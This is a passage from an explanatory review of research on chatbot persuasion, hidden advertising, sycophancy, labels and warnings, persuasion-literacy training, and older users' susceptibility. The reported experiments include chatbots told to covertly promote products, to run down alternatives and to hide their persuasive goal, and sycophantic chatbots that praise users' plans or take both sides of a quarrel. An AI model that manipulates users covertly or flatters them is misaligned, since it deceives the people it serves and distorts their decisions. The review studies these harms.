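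Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement such as "Paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices" on a 100-point scale. The average rating rose by 3.3 points. That average covers all five incentives and mixes harmful, helpful and neutral chatbots, so it doesn't estimate how well hidden selling works. The typical participant's rating barely changed, but some ratings rose or fell a lot.

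Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations. With one exception, the scores did not correlate significantly with how far people's beliefs had moved, and the exception was a weak correlation of 0.14. A company that used such methods to decide which replies needed a warning could flag crude sales talk that convinced nobody and miss subtle persuasion that worked.

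The experiment did not test a label, and it is hard to see where one would go. If a chatbot tells a worried user that paid apps tend to work better than free exercises, the advice would benefit a company that sells apps, but it does not promote a particular product that the company could label "Sponsored".

### Notices that reveal the chatbot's instructions

A notice can describe the chatbot's goal instead of marking a product. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one in July 2026, just before a European Union rule took effect that requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. A third of the participants saw no notice, and another third saw a card and a banner stating that the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the same card and banner, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions,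 including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to conceal its goal.

The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. Almost everyone who saw the AI label remembered it, but 98 to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. With the instructions on the card, opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much. People who read the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, argued back more and found the chatbot colder. They did not become significantly angrier, so reactance is unlikely to be the main explanation.

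The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether people already supported the policy. This counts against the idea that warnings help only when a chatbot argues against the user's opinion. But arguing for a policy someone supports differs from praising their conduct, and there was much weaker evidence of any benefit in the experiment with sycophancy banners, where the chatbot endorsed people's conduct.

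It is unclear why this notice worked so much better than Salvi's labels. Salvi's participants also knew that the chatbot would promote something, but not how, and nobody told them that it would play down the other books. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could read what method of persuasion the chatbot used. They also had an existing opinion about the policy to compare with the chatbot's arguments, while someone choosing among five unfamiliar books knows little except what the chatbot says about them.

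Researchers could test the first explanation by adding one sentence to Salvi's warning: "This assistant may describe other books less favourably." If sponsored choices fell well below 55.5%, then leaving the assistant's method out of the original warning would have mattered. If they did not, the shoppers' lack of independent knowledge would be a more likely reason. The notice would also depend on the honesty of whoever wrote it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, and people might stop reading it after seeing it many times.

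### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI had once described advertising as a last resort, but it began to test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and over 100,000 advertisers had used them. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83 and reports that there were 20,000 advertisers in late August. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), which announced the expansion to 31 European countries in August, confirmed that only people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan would see advertisements.

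Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisements carry a "sponsored" label, appear visually separate from the answer and do not influence it. During the test, the company excluded them from conversations about sensitive topics such as health and politics, and did not show them to users who said they were under 18 or seemed to be. Free users can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer daily messages. In Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*, the OpenAI executive Assad Awan describes advertisements and answers as both visually and technically separate. OpenAI repeated its promises about labels and independent answers in August, in *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*.

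The conversation affects which advertisement appears, although advertisements do not affect the answer. OpenAI matches advertisements to the current topic and, during the test, also to the user's past chats and responses to earlier advertisements. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model infers what the user wants over several messages and that the system then runs an auction among advertisers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the auction weighs relevance as well as price, and advertisers pay for views or clicks.

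Advertisements have also spread beyond the space below the answer. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports a test of advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows picture advertisements that appear while the user waits for an image. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*, reports that later that month OpenAI introduced a wider standard format and opened multi-image advertisements to all advertisers. The first test included only logged-in adults, but Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reports that advertisers in the United States can also reach people who haven't logged in.

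Google shows advertisements by default in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and takes them from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. It introduced them on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to 11 more countries by December. Perplexity, an AI search service, lets people view product cards and buy directly. A card is not necessarily an advertisement, but users may find it hard to tell whether anyone paid for its position.

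Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reports that under this pledge, users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and Claude will not promote other companies' products unless asked. This removes one ulterior motive, but Anthropic still has an interest in users renewing their subscriptions.

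### How these formats differ from the experiments

Salvi's persuading chatbot praised sponsored books in its own replies and criticised the others. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should do neither, and the advertiser's message should stay within a labelled box. The 61.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how strongly ChatGPT's advertisements influence people. The neutral chat is a closer comparison, and paid placement had only a small effect there. However, its sponsored books were chosen at random and had no labels. OpenAI picks advertisements to suit the conversation, which could make them more persuasive and more useful.

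Tang's chatbot also differs from ChatGPT's standard format because it mixed advertisements into its sentences. ChatGPT's separate box should be easier to recognise, but none of these experiments tested one beside an answer. It is therefore unknown how many users notice the label or whether the label affects what they buy.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that advertising had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. Both results could occur if people recognise the advertisements and find them useful, but also if people ignore the advertisements or mistake them for part of the answer. To tell which is happening, the company would need to ask users what they had seen and who had paid for it.

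Outsiders also can't tell from the label whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after a brand starts to advertise, and check whether the answers mention that brand more often or describe its competitors less favourably. They would need to compare the results with those for a similar brand that doesn't advertise, because the model's knowledge and general behaviour also change over time. This test could detect a change in ChatGPT's recommendations even if every advertisement were labelled correctly.

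A chatbot's answer can make an advertisement more effective even when the two are clearly separated. Suppose ChatGPT tells Ruth that her candle shop is a bold idea, and a labelled advertisement for bulk wax appears below. The supplier did not pay for the praise, and the label is accurate, but Ruth is more likely to order wax after hearing her idea praised. Because only the advertisement is labelled as paid, she might reasonably conclude that the rest of the screen has no commercial value to anyone.

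One format that OpenAI is testing is much closer to the experiments. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced the format, called Sponsored Agents, in September 2026. A user who clicks on an advertisement in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Because users have to click on an advertisement first, they may recognise the selling motive more easily than Salvi's participants did. A label on the agent, unlike one on a single book, could cover everything it says, including any criticism of competitors.

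But the agent appears inside ChatGPT, where the user may be used to advice that no advertiser has influenced. If she trusts the agent as much as she trusts ChatGPT, she will be in much the same position as the readers in Salvi's labelled group. They were also told that the chatbot was promoting products, and more than half of them chose a promoted product.

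## Whether teaching people about persuasion protects them

People see a label or warning while someone is trying to influence them, but a lesson comes earlier and could in principle prepare them for tactics that nobody has labelled. Schools have long taught children about advertising with this aim, and some now teach them about chatbots.

Advertising literacy is the ability to identify advertising, understand its purpose and evaluate it critically. A person can have one part of this ability without the others. Ruth may see that the offer of bulk wax below her chatbot's answer is an advertisement rather than part of the answer, and know that the supplier wants her to buy. But she uses this knowledge only if it comes to mind while she is looking at the offer and thinking about her shop. A quiz can test whether people identify and understand advertising, but whether they use what they know is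 harder to test because asking about it reminds them to do it.

### Children who know what advertisements are for

*Does advertising literacy mediate the effects of advertising on children?* (Livingstone and Helsper, 2006) compared research on children's understanding of advertising with research on its effects, particularly on their choice of food. If literacy protects children, advertising should affect them less as they grow up and become more media literate. Contrary to a common assumption, the evidence did not suggest that advertising affected young children more than teenagers.

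Livingstone and Helsper explain this with a dual-process model, in which people can be persuaded either by thinking about a message or by reacting to it with little thought. They argue that different kinds of persuasion work at different ages because literacy differs. A song might persuade a six-year-old, while a fifteen-year-old might need an argument. Literacy would change which advertisements work on a child, but not how well advertising works overall. Chatbot users could have the same problem if they learn to distrust superlatives but are still swayed by restrained, well-argued agreement.

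Comparing age groups can't show whether advertising literacy protects people, because teenagers also differ from young children in their money, tastes and friends. Advertising might affect teenagers even more if they lacked that literacy. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg tested the effect of literacy more directly in *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, a survey of 296 children aged 8 to 12. They looked at whether the link between watching more television advertising and wanting the advertised products was weaker among children who recognised advertising and understood its intent. Finding that these children wanted fewer products would not have been enough, because a child can want fewer toys than her classmates and still want more of them after every commercial.

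According to CCAM's *Announcement dissertation defence Esther Rozendaal*, Rozendaal concludes in her doctoral thesis that increasing children's advertising literacy is not enough, and that children also need help using what they know as a defence.

Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues argue in *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* (2011) that modern advertising for children appeals mainly to their emotions, so they give it little thought and don't recall what they know about advertising. The article therefore adds two things to the usual definition of advertising literacy: whether children actually use their knowledge, and their general attitude towards advertising, such as dislike, which can protect them without much thought. A child who dislikes all advertising doesn't need to analyse each advertisement, but she will also dismiss the honest ones.

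A child also has to stop before acting on her first reaction if she is to use what she knows about persuasion. Rhianne Hoek and colleagues (2020) found that inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, is important for countering the effects of advertising.

Adults may have the same difficulty when they are busy, as Campbell and Kirmani's customers were. A chatbot conversation is often pleasant, personal and part of another task, so someone who could explain sycophancy in an exam might not think of it when a chatbot praises her novel.

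### How far knowledge changes adults' reactions

Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi combined the results of many consumer studies in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021). Most earlier research had found that persuasion knowledge makes people resist more and judge marketers' actions less favourably, but the findings varied considerably.

The retail blog post *Cruise Through When People Suspect Selling* (Rimtailing, 2022) summarises the analysis, which covered 171 datasets. According to the post, people who know someone is trying to persuade them are more likely to form a negative impression and decide against buying, and this knowledge halves the persuasive effect of advertising.

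That is a large effect, but it applies to people who suspect a selling motive at the time. A lesson can produce it only in those who remember what they learned when they need it. If 30% of former pupils think of the motive when they see an advertisement, and doing so halves the advertisement's effect on them, the average effect falls by only 15%.

Rimtailing reports that persuasion knowledge weakens a pitch more when the pitch seems personalised, or when the product is unfamiliar or people have to try it before they can judge it. The effect is smaller when people are highly involved in the decision. By these results, a user like Ruth should react strongly once she suspects a motive, because the praise for her shop is personal. But she also cares a great deal about the decision, so the suspicion may have little effect on what she does.

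Persuasion knowledge also had more effect on adults than on children and teenagers, which fits the view that children have trouble using what they know. It had more effect on Americans than on people in the other countries studied. Orchinik and Rand tested their warnings on Americans, and Salvi and colleagues did the same with their labels, so the warnings and labels may have less effect elsewhere.

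It isn't clear why persuasion knowledge works better in some situations than in others. After reviewing thirty years of research, Isaac and Calder call for more theory to explain the observed effects. They suggest looking at dual-process theories like the one Livingstone and Helsper used.

### Lessons about voice assistants

Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*, wrote two roughly 25-minute online lessons about voice assistants such as Alexa. One explained why people treat technology as if it were human. The other taught persuasion tactics and defences against them, with examples such as an assistant that prolongs a conversation by praising the user and asking questions, which can lead the user to reveal personal information.

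Thirty-six students took the lesson on human-like technology, and 34 took the one on tactics. They rated themselves from 1 to 5 before and after. Among those who took the lesson on tactics, awareness that assistants try to persuade and sell rose from 2.98 to 3.73, and trust in assistants fell from 2.35 to 1.92. Students' belief that they could recognise attempts at persuasion also rose, from 3.00 to 3.44, but their belief that they could resist such attempts stayed at 3.29.

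After the lesson on human-like technology, students were less confident that they could avoid an assistant's influence (3.42 before, 3.00 after). Markus and colleagues think the students may have suddenly realised how much assistants can affect them. If so, the lesson made them more realistic. But it taught no defences, so they may instead have felt more helpless.

The study had no comparison group that went without the lesson, and students answered the same questions twice within one session. Some of the change in their answers could come from students repeating what the lesson had just told them. Nearly half the students used voice assistants less than once a month or never. The researchers did not test whether an assistant could still influence students after the lesson.

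### A short text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured behaviour. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The other, longer text also explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text.

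Each student then got eight mathematical puzzles, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o. Four recommendations were right, and four were wrong but looked trustworthy at first. Students could accept each recommendation or choose another answer.

| Text | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Introduction and AI literacy | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |

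Students who had read the longer text became more suspicious, but no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. On average, they accepted one fewer recommendation out of eight, and about 70% of that reduction was in correct advice. Only the fall in acceptance of correct advice was statistically reliable.

Because there were so few students, the text's true effect on accepting wrong advice could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, based on the paper's averages and standard deviations. Students who took longer to decide accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, so they may have used the extra time to find reasons to reject advice.

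Even when students rejected wrong advice, they found the right answer only 22 times out of 69. Similarly, a user who recognises that a chatbot is flattering her business plan may still not know whether the plan is good.

Puppart and Aru cite earlier trials with better results. Chiang and Yin (2021) warned people that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data, which made them rely less on its mistakes. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text made people less likely either to accept wrong advice or to reject right advice. Those trials used simulated AI systems, whose advice may be easier to doubt than a fluent explanation from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning also told people when to be careful, which a general account of ChatGPT's weaknesses does not.

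### A workshop with practice

Longer training with practice has changed what pupils do. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory reply, tried it, judged the reply, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if necessary.

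Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers did not tell the pupils that half the prompts left out important information.

Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

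Pupils showed little sign of the indiscriminate rejection that Puppart and Aru found. Both groups accepted most of the complete prompts (74.4% and 79.2%), and the difference between them was not reliable. Untrained pupils did worse when they replaced a complete prompt with their own, but trained pupils didn't. However, the workshop did not make pupils reliably better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest it may instead have helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it.

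The researchers could not assign pupils at random because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. They also left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. The groups may therefore have differed in scientific ability or diligence. Nobody knows whether the habits lasted beyond two days. The workshop also did not cover sycophancy. Pupils practised noticing when a reply failed to answer a question, but a flattering reply may answer it fully.

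The three studies measured different things, and changes in what people said about themselves did not go with better behaviour.

| Training | What people reported | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson on voice assistants' tactics (Markus and colleagues) | More knowledge of persuasion and less trust, but no greater ability to resist | Not measured |
| Four-minute text on ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | Better informed about how it works and how to use it | Rejected more correct advice, with no reliable change for wrong advice |
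| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | Little change in views of AI | Accepted fewer incomplete prompts and asked more follow-up questions |

In Clerc's study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about generative AI barely correlated with their scores. Shi and colleagues found no clear link between AI literacy and recognising manipulative replies. A school that judged its lessons by a questionnaire could therefore drop a lesson that changes what pupils do in favour of one that only makes them feel informed.

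### The cost of teaching distrust

Suspicion does more harm the more often advice is right. Half the recommendations in Puppart and Aru's experiment were wrong, which made it unusually favourable to suspicion. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 recommendations and 90 are right. At the rates in their experiment, the longer text would lead students to reject about 16 more correct recommendations and accept about one fewer wrong one. In practice, students might grow less suspicious of a chatbot that was usually right, but a lesson in general distrust would work against that.

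Students sometimes make more mistakes by ignoring a chatbot than by believing it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students answering quiz questions with ChatGPT, found that they ignored correct suggestions and answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, but followed incorrect suggestions in only about 4%.

Encouraging people to be sceptical of an AI's advice may not help, even when the advice is getting worse. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI. The researchers lowered the quality of the advice as the experiment went on. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

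A lesson that reduces people's use of AI does not necessarily protect them. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI writing tool after learning that it might hold values. This suggests that a brief explanation can change how people work, but it helps them only if the suggestions they reject are worse than their own words.

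*Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Johnson and Hang, 2020) reports five studies of consumers. Those with a stronger desire to make sense of the world noticed real persuasion but also imagined persuasion that wasn't there. Those who were better at making sense of things had more accurate beliefs. A lesson that motivates people to look for manipulation without making them better at judging it could therefore increase false alarms.

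Distrust can also lead users to ignore useful criticism. In Chandra's model, disagreement from a sycophantic chatbot is much more informative than agreement, but a user who has learned only that chatbots are unreliable may discount both. If Ruth's chatbot warns her that she has no sales estimate, she can dismiss the warning as just another thing a chatbot said. She needs the narrower lesson that a chatbot's praise deserves little weight but its objections should be taken seriously.

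### Showing people that they were fooled

*Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) reports that a lesson on judging advertisements that appeal to authority made people more sceptical of deceptive advertisements but not of honest ones. The lesson taught that such an appeal is legitimate if the person shown is an expert on the product, but not if, for example, the "stockbroker" is a model in a suit.

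After the lesson, advertisements with false authorities persuaded people less, and those with real ones persuaded them more. In a second experiment, the resistance extended to advertisements that had not been part of the lesson, lasted for some time, and appeared outside the laboratory.

The third experiment dealt with people's belief that advertising fools only others. The researchers told some participants they were vulnerable too. They had others look at an advertisement with a false authority and write down how convincing it was, then told them that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, they had been fooled. This demonstration made people the most resistant to deceptive advertisements. Telling people they were vulnerable was much less effective.

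Sagarin and colleagues concluded that people resist an appeal when they see both that it is unduly manipulative and that it could work on them. Most lessons about AI deal mainly with how the technology works and fails, and may not change people's confidence in themselves. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which everyone who used ChatGPT overestimated their performance, and people with more AI literacy overestimated it more than novices. That study wasn't about flattery, but people who think their knowledge protects them have less reason to check a compliment.

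Researchers do not appear to have given users such a demonstration of sycophancy and then tested them on new flattery. Ibrahim's labels only told people that they were vulnerable. Carro came closer by letting some participants see that the chatbot had endorsed their mistakes, but did not test whether they could then resist subtler agreement from another chatbot.

Sagarin's method may not transfer easily to chatbots. His participants could ask whether the person in each advertisement was a real expert, but no question that simple exposes an inflated compliment. The best substitute is a chatbot's habit of siding with both parties in a quarrel, which researchers can use to show a user that the approval she found convincing did not depend on her being right.

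### An experiment on flattery

In such an experiment, everyone would first describe a recent quarrel to a sycophantic chatbot and rate how fair and convincing its reply was. The researchers would then divide participants at random into three groups:

- The demonstration group would see the chatbot's reply to the same quarrel as the other person might have told it. If it took that person's side too, the researchers would point this out beside the participant's own rating of the first reply.
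- The information group would read that chatbots often side with both parties and that anyone can be taken in, with an example from a stranger's quarrel.
- The control group would read something unrelated to flattery.

A week later, participants would discuss a piece of their own work, such as a short business plan, with a new chatbot. Half of each group would get a sycophantic chatbot and half a balanced one. The new subject would test whether participants had learned more than that chatbots can't judge quarrels. Participants would then rate the quality of their work, as would independent judges who had not seen the conversations.

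The researchers would compare how far flattery raised people's estimates in each group. If the demonstration worked, the increase would be smaller in the demonstration group than in the information group, and people would still accept sound criticism from the balanced chatbot. If they ignored that criticism too, the demonstration would have made them distrustful in general.

Some participants would see through the first reply, so the researchers could not truthfully tell them that they had been fooled. Excluding them only from the demonstration group would make that group more gullible than the others, so the comparison should include everyone. If the demonstration retells a quarrel from the other side, the new version may also contain different facts that justify a different verdict. The researchers could avoid this by keeping the facts the same and changing only who is speaking.

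The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a flattering chatbot normally raises people's estimates by 0.35 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and the demonstration halves that effect. The researchers would need about 1,000 people for each combination of group and chatbot, or roughly 6,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two groups. With 36 students, Puppart and Aru probably would not have noticed even if a demonstration had removed the whole effect.

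## Older users

Most participants in the training experiments were at school or university, but people often worry more about older people. This worry has already shaped the law. *The Age of Fraud* (Toomey, 2023) describes how US states and the federal government introduced harsher punishments for scams aimed at older adults and let banks monitor and quickly freeze older clients' accounts. Legislators did this without a thorough empirical understanding of whether older people fall for scams more often than others.

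The belief that older people are easier to persuade combines several claims. Older users may forget where they heard something, trust a friendly manner too readily, or miss a tactic in unfamiliar software. They may also have decades of experience with salespeople. These factors can change in different directions with age, so an older user could be worse than a younger one at spotting flattery and still be harmed less by it.

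### How often older people fall for fraud

Surveys of fraud count real losses, though fraud is an extreme case of persuasion. Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) reviewed such surveys in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence* and found no clear sign that older people are defrauded more often, and some evidence that they are defrauded less often. They considered either conclusion premature because the surveys had flaws. Ross told Infotel (2014) that laboratory studies had shown a potential vulnerability but "never actually assess consumer fraud". Outside the laboratory, experience may protect older people, as may changes in their goals, income and willingness to take risks.

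A later and larger American survey, conducted in 2017, questioned about 51,200 adults on seven types of fraud. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* (2024), 1.33% of people aged 60 or over had lost money to fraud in the previous 12 months, compared with 1.21% of younger adults, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization*, which used surveys of older Americans from 2008 to 2012, found that reports of fraud became less common with age.

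However, DeLiema and colleagues (2018) cite a 2013 survey by the FINRA Investor Education Foundation in which older Americans were more likely to be targeted with potentially fraudulent offers, and more likely to lose money when targeted. If both were true of fraud in general, older people should lose money to it more often, but in the 2017 survey they did not. The two surveys may have counted different things.

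The overall rate of fraud losses depends on how many people fraudsters approach as well as how many give in. Suppose fraudsters approach 40 of 100 older people and 20 of 100 younger ones, and one person in each group loses money. The rates are equal, but older people gave in half as often when approached. If older people shop and invest less, giving fraudsters fewer chances, equal rates could instead mean they are more vulnerable. Harm from chatbots also depends on how much people use them. Someone who believes a chatbot's compliments but uses it once a month may come to less harm than a sceptic who uses one all day.

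These surveys also count only the fraud that victims notice, remember and admit to. If older people are worse at recognising deception, they will under-report it, and household surveys probably miss many people with dementia. Older people may also be harmed more even if they are defrauded at the same rate, since the National Institute of Justice cites research in which older victims lost more money on average.

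### Remembering the claim but not the warning

One way age could make persuasion easier is through memory. People can remember a statement without remembering where it came from or whether anyone told them it was false. *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 32 people aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. Participants read 36 health claims, such as that aspirin destroys tooth enamel, each followed immediately by the word "true" or "false". Half the claims appeared once with their label, and half appeared three times.

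Either 30 minutes or three days later, participants saw the claims again, mixed with new ones, and said whether each was true, false or new. The table gives the share of "false" claims that they called true.

| Participants and delay | Labelled false once | Labelled false three times |
|---|---|---|
| Older, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older, three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger, three days | 24% | 14% |

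Half an hour later, repeated warnings that claims were false had helped the older participants, so they must have taken the warnings in. After three days, the same repetition made them more likely to believe the claims. Skurnik and colleagues explain that a claim stays familiar after people forget it was labelled false, and that older people forget the label sooner. Without the label, a familiar claim tends to seem true.

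In a second experiment, 51 younger and 31 older adults saw some claims twice with question marks, then a third time labelled true or false. Twenty minutes later, older participants called 35% of the false claims they had seen three times true, compared with 24% of those they had seen only once. Younger participants showed no reliable bias. A user who learns about sycophancy after weeks of the same praise is in a similar position, because the praise is already familiar.

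The three-day result for older people comes from only about 16 participants. Those who were warned three times also read the claim three times, and no group read it three times without a warning, so the experiment doesn't show that omitting the warnings would have been better. The result also doesn't apply equally to every warning about chatbots. A correction that quotes a particular compliment is riskier than a banner stating that a chatbot may agree with people when they are wrong, because the banner doesn't repeat the compliment. If someone tells Ruth three times that it's false that candle shops rarely fail, she may later remember only that candle shops rarely fail. Telling her how many do fail would avoid the problem.

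People rely less on memory when the text is still on the screen, but this may help younger people more. Gaeth and Heath (1987), in *The Cognitive Processing of Misleading Advertising in Young and Old Adults*, found no difference between age groups when people judged misleading advertisements from memory. When they could look at the advertisement while answering, younger adults were harder to mislead than older adults. Checking a claim against the exact wording takes attention, and older people may have less of it to spare. If so, they would benefit less from scrolling back through a conversation, particularly when they are busy.

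Training made both groups less susceptible, but it also made the younger adults worse at telling potentially misleading claims from sound ones. Gaeth and Heath did not find this side effect in the older group. Similarly to the younger adults, Puppart and Aru's students rejected more of ChatGPT's correct advice after a short lesson. Older people may therefore be at least as able as students to learn useful suspicion.

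Susceptibility can also depend on the topic. In *Effects of age on memory for pragmatic implications in advertising*, an eye-tracking study of misleading advertisements, older participants were misled more often about health products than about other products, while younger participants showed no difference. A test limited to headphones or holidays might miss the questions on which older users most need good advice.

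### Trust in faces and partners

Another explanation for older people's supposed vulnerability is that they trust too easily. *Neural and behavioral bases of age differences in perceptions of trust* (Castle, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2012) compared how older and younger people rated photographs of faces chosen to look trustworthy, neutral or untrustworthy. The study had 119 participants aged 55 to 84 and 24 aged 20 to 42, according to the US National Institutes of Health. The two groups gave similar ratings to the trustworthy-looking and neutral faces, but older people rated the untrustworthy-looking ones as more trustworthy and approachable than younger people did. Brain scans also showed that older people had a weaker response to these faces in the anterior insula, an area associated with gut feelings.

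Castle and colleagues suggest that this muted response may partly explain vulnerability to fraud. But a person who looks untrustworthy may be honest, so ignoring looks isn't necessarily a mistake. The maker of a companion app is also unlikely to choose an untrustworthy-looking face, and there was no age difference to exploit with trustworthy-looking faces.

Bailey and Leon's *A systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in trust* (2019) combined 38 data sets and found that older adults were more trusting than younger adults (g = 0.22). At this effect size, a randomly chosen older person would be more trusting than a randomly chosen younger one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The gap was wider when the signs of trustworthiness were neutral (0.31) or negative (0.33), and not reliable when they were positive (0.15). Western Sydney University's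 *The trust trap* (2019) adds that the gap appeared both for superficial signs, such as faces, and for genuine ones, such as past behaviour.

This modest difference does not always appear when people deal with one another. In the first study of *Trust and trustworthiness in young and older adults*, older participants were more likely than younger ones to invest money with simulated partners. In the second, 61 younger and 67 older adults played investment games with real people, some of them face to face, and the two groups trusted their partners equally.

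In a study by Marilyn Horta and colleagues, reported in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, 129 adults aged 67 or over were less likely than 143 aged 18 to 33 to identify when a trustworthy-looking person was behaving in an untrustworthy way. An older user might similarly hold on to a good first impression of a chatbot after its advice has turned out badly. But the participants were judging human faces, which most chatbots don't have, and the results may not carry over to a warm voice or a friendly style of writing.

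### Recognising tactics on a screen

Younger people seem better at spotting some commercial tactics online. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, surveyed 406 British adults about "dark patterns", interface designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Participants saw ten screens for 10 to 40 seconds each, then described any element that might influence them. Nine of the screens contained a dark pattern, such as a video that starts automatically when the last one ends, or an offer whose refusal button reads "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes".

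The table shows how many more or fewer of the nine designs each group recognised, after adjustment for the other characteristics the researchers measured.

| Group | Compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 24 | 56 and over | +1.09 | 0.35 to 1.83 |
| 24 to 39 | 56 and over | +0.60 | 0.04 to 1.16 |
| 40 to 55 | 56 and over | +0.28 | −0.25 to 0.81 |
| High-school diploma or less | Vocational training or bachelor's degree | −0.80 | −1.26 to −0.33 |

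Education mattered about as much as age. Together, the measured characteristics explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so many people in their sixties will have outscored people in their twenties. The time limit may also have lowered the scores of slower readers who would have spotted the trick with another half-minute. Only three participants were 75 or over, and people who take online surveys are probably more comfortable using the internet than others their age.

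After an explanation of each design, participants rated how likely it was to influence them, and these ratings did not differ significantly by age. However, older participants tended to think that online designs in general influenced them less. One wrote, "Being elderly I find it relatively easy to avoid being manipulated". That may be true of someone who buys little online, or it may be overconfidence. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues asked people to predict their behaviour but did not observe it, so the survey is evidence about recognition, not resistance.

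Michelle Amazeen and Bartosz Wojdynski found a similar result with an advertisement that looked like a news article. They showed it to 738 American adults, and those who recognised it as advertising tended to be younger, more educated, and reading the news for information. The article was a 515-word piece about smartphone banking made for Bank of America and labelled as an advertisement, according to Boston University's *In the Fake News Era, Native Ads Are Muddying the Waters*.

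Fewer than one in ten participants recognised the advertisement, however. The comparison by age therefore depends on at most 73 people, and the great majority of younger readers must have missed the advertisement too. In a hypothetical case where 12% of younger readers and 5% of older ones recognise an advertisement, younger readers are more than twice as likely to recognise it, but 88% of them are still fooled. A publisher would help older readers more by making the label clearer to everyone than by raising their recognition rate to that of younger readers.

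Experience may compensate for some age-related losses until late in life. A University of Florida (2022) article on fake news reports that only people aged 70 or over were less able to detect it. Within that group, those who felt more positive and consumed news often were the most likely to process information superficially. Flattery puts people in a good mood, so it might encourage superficial reading. However, the study did not test flattery, and cheerful people may differ in other ways.

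### Age, generation and circumstances

Most of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning that they compare people of different ages at one time, so they cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a particular period. In the survey that Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues ran on 7 July 2020, the youngest participants may have recognised more designs because they read and reacted faster, or because they had grown up with online shops. They will lose their speed as they age but could keep their familiarity with online shops.

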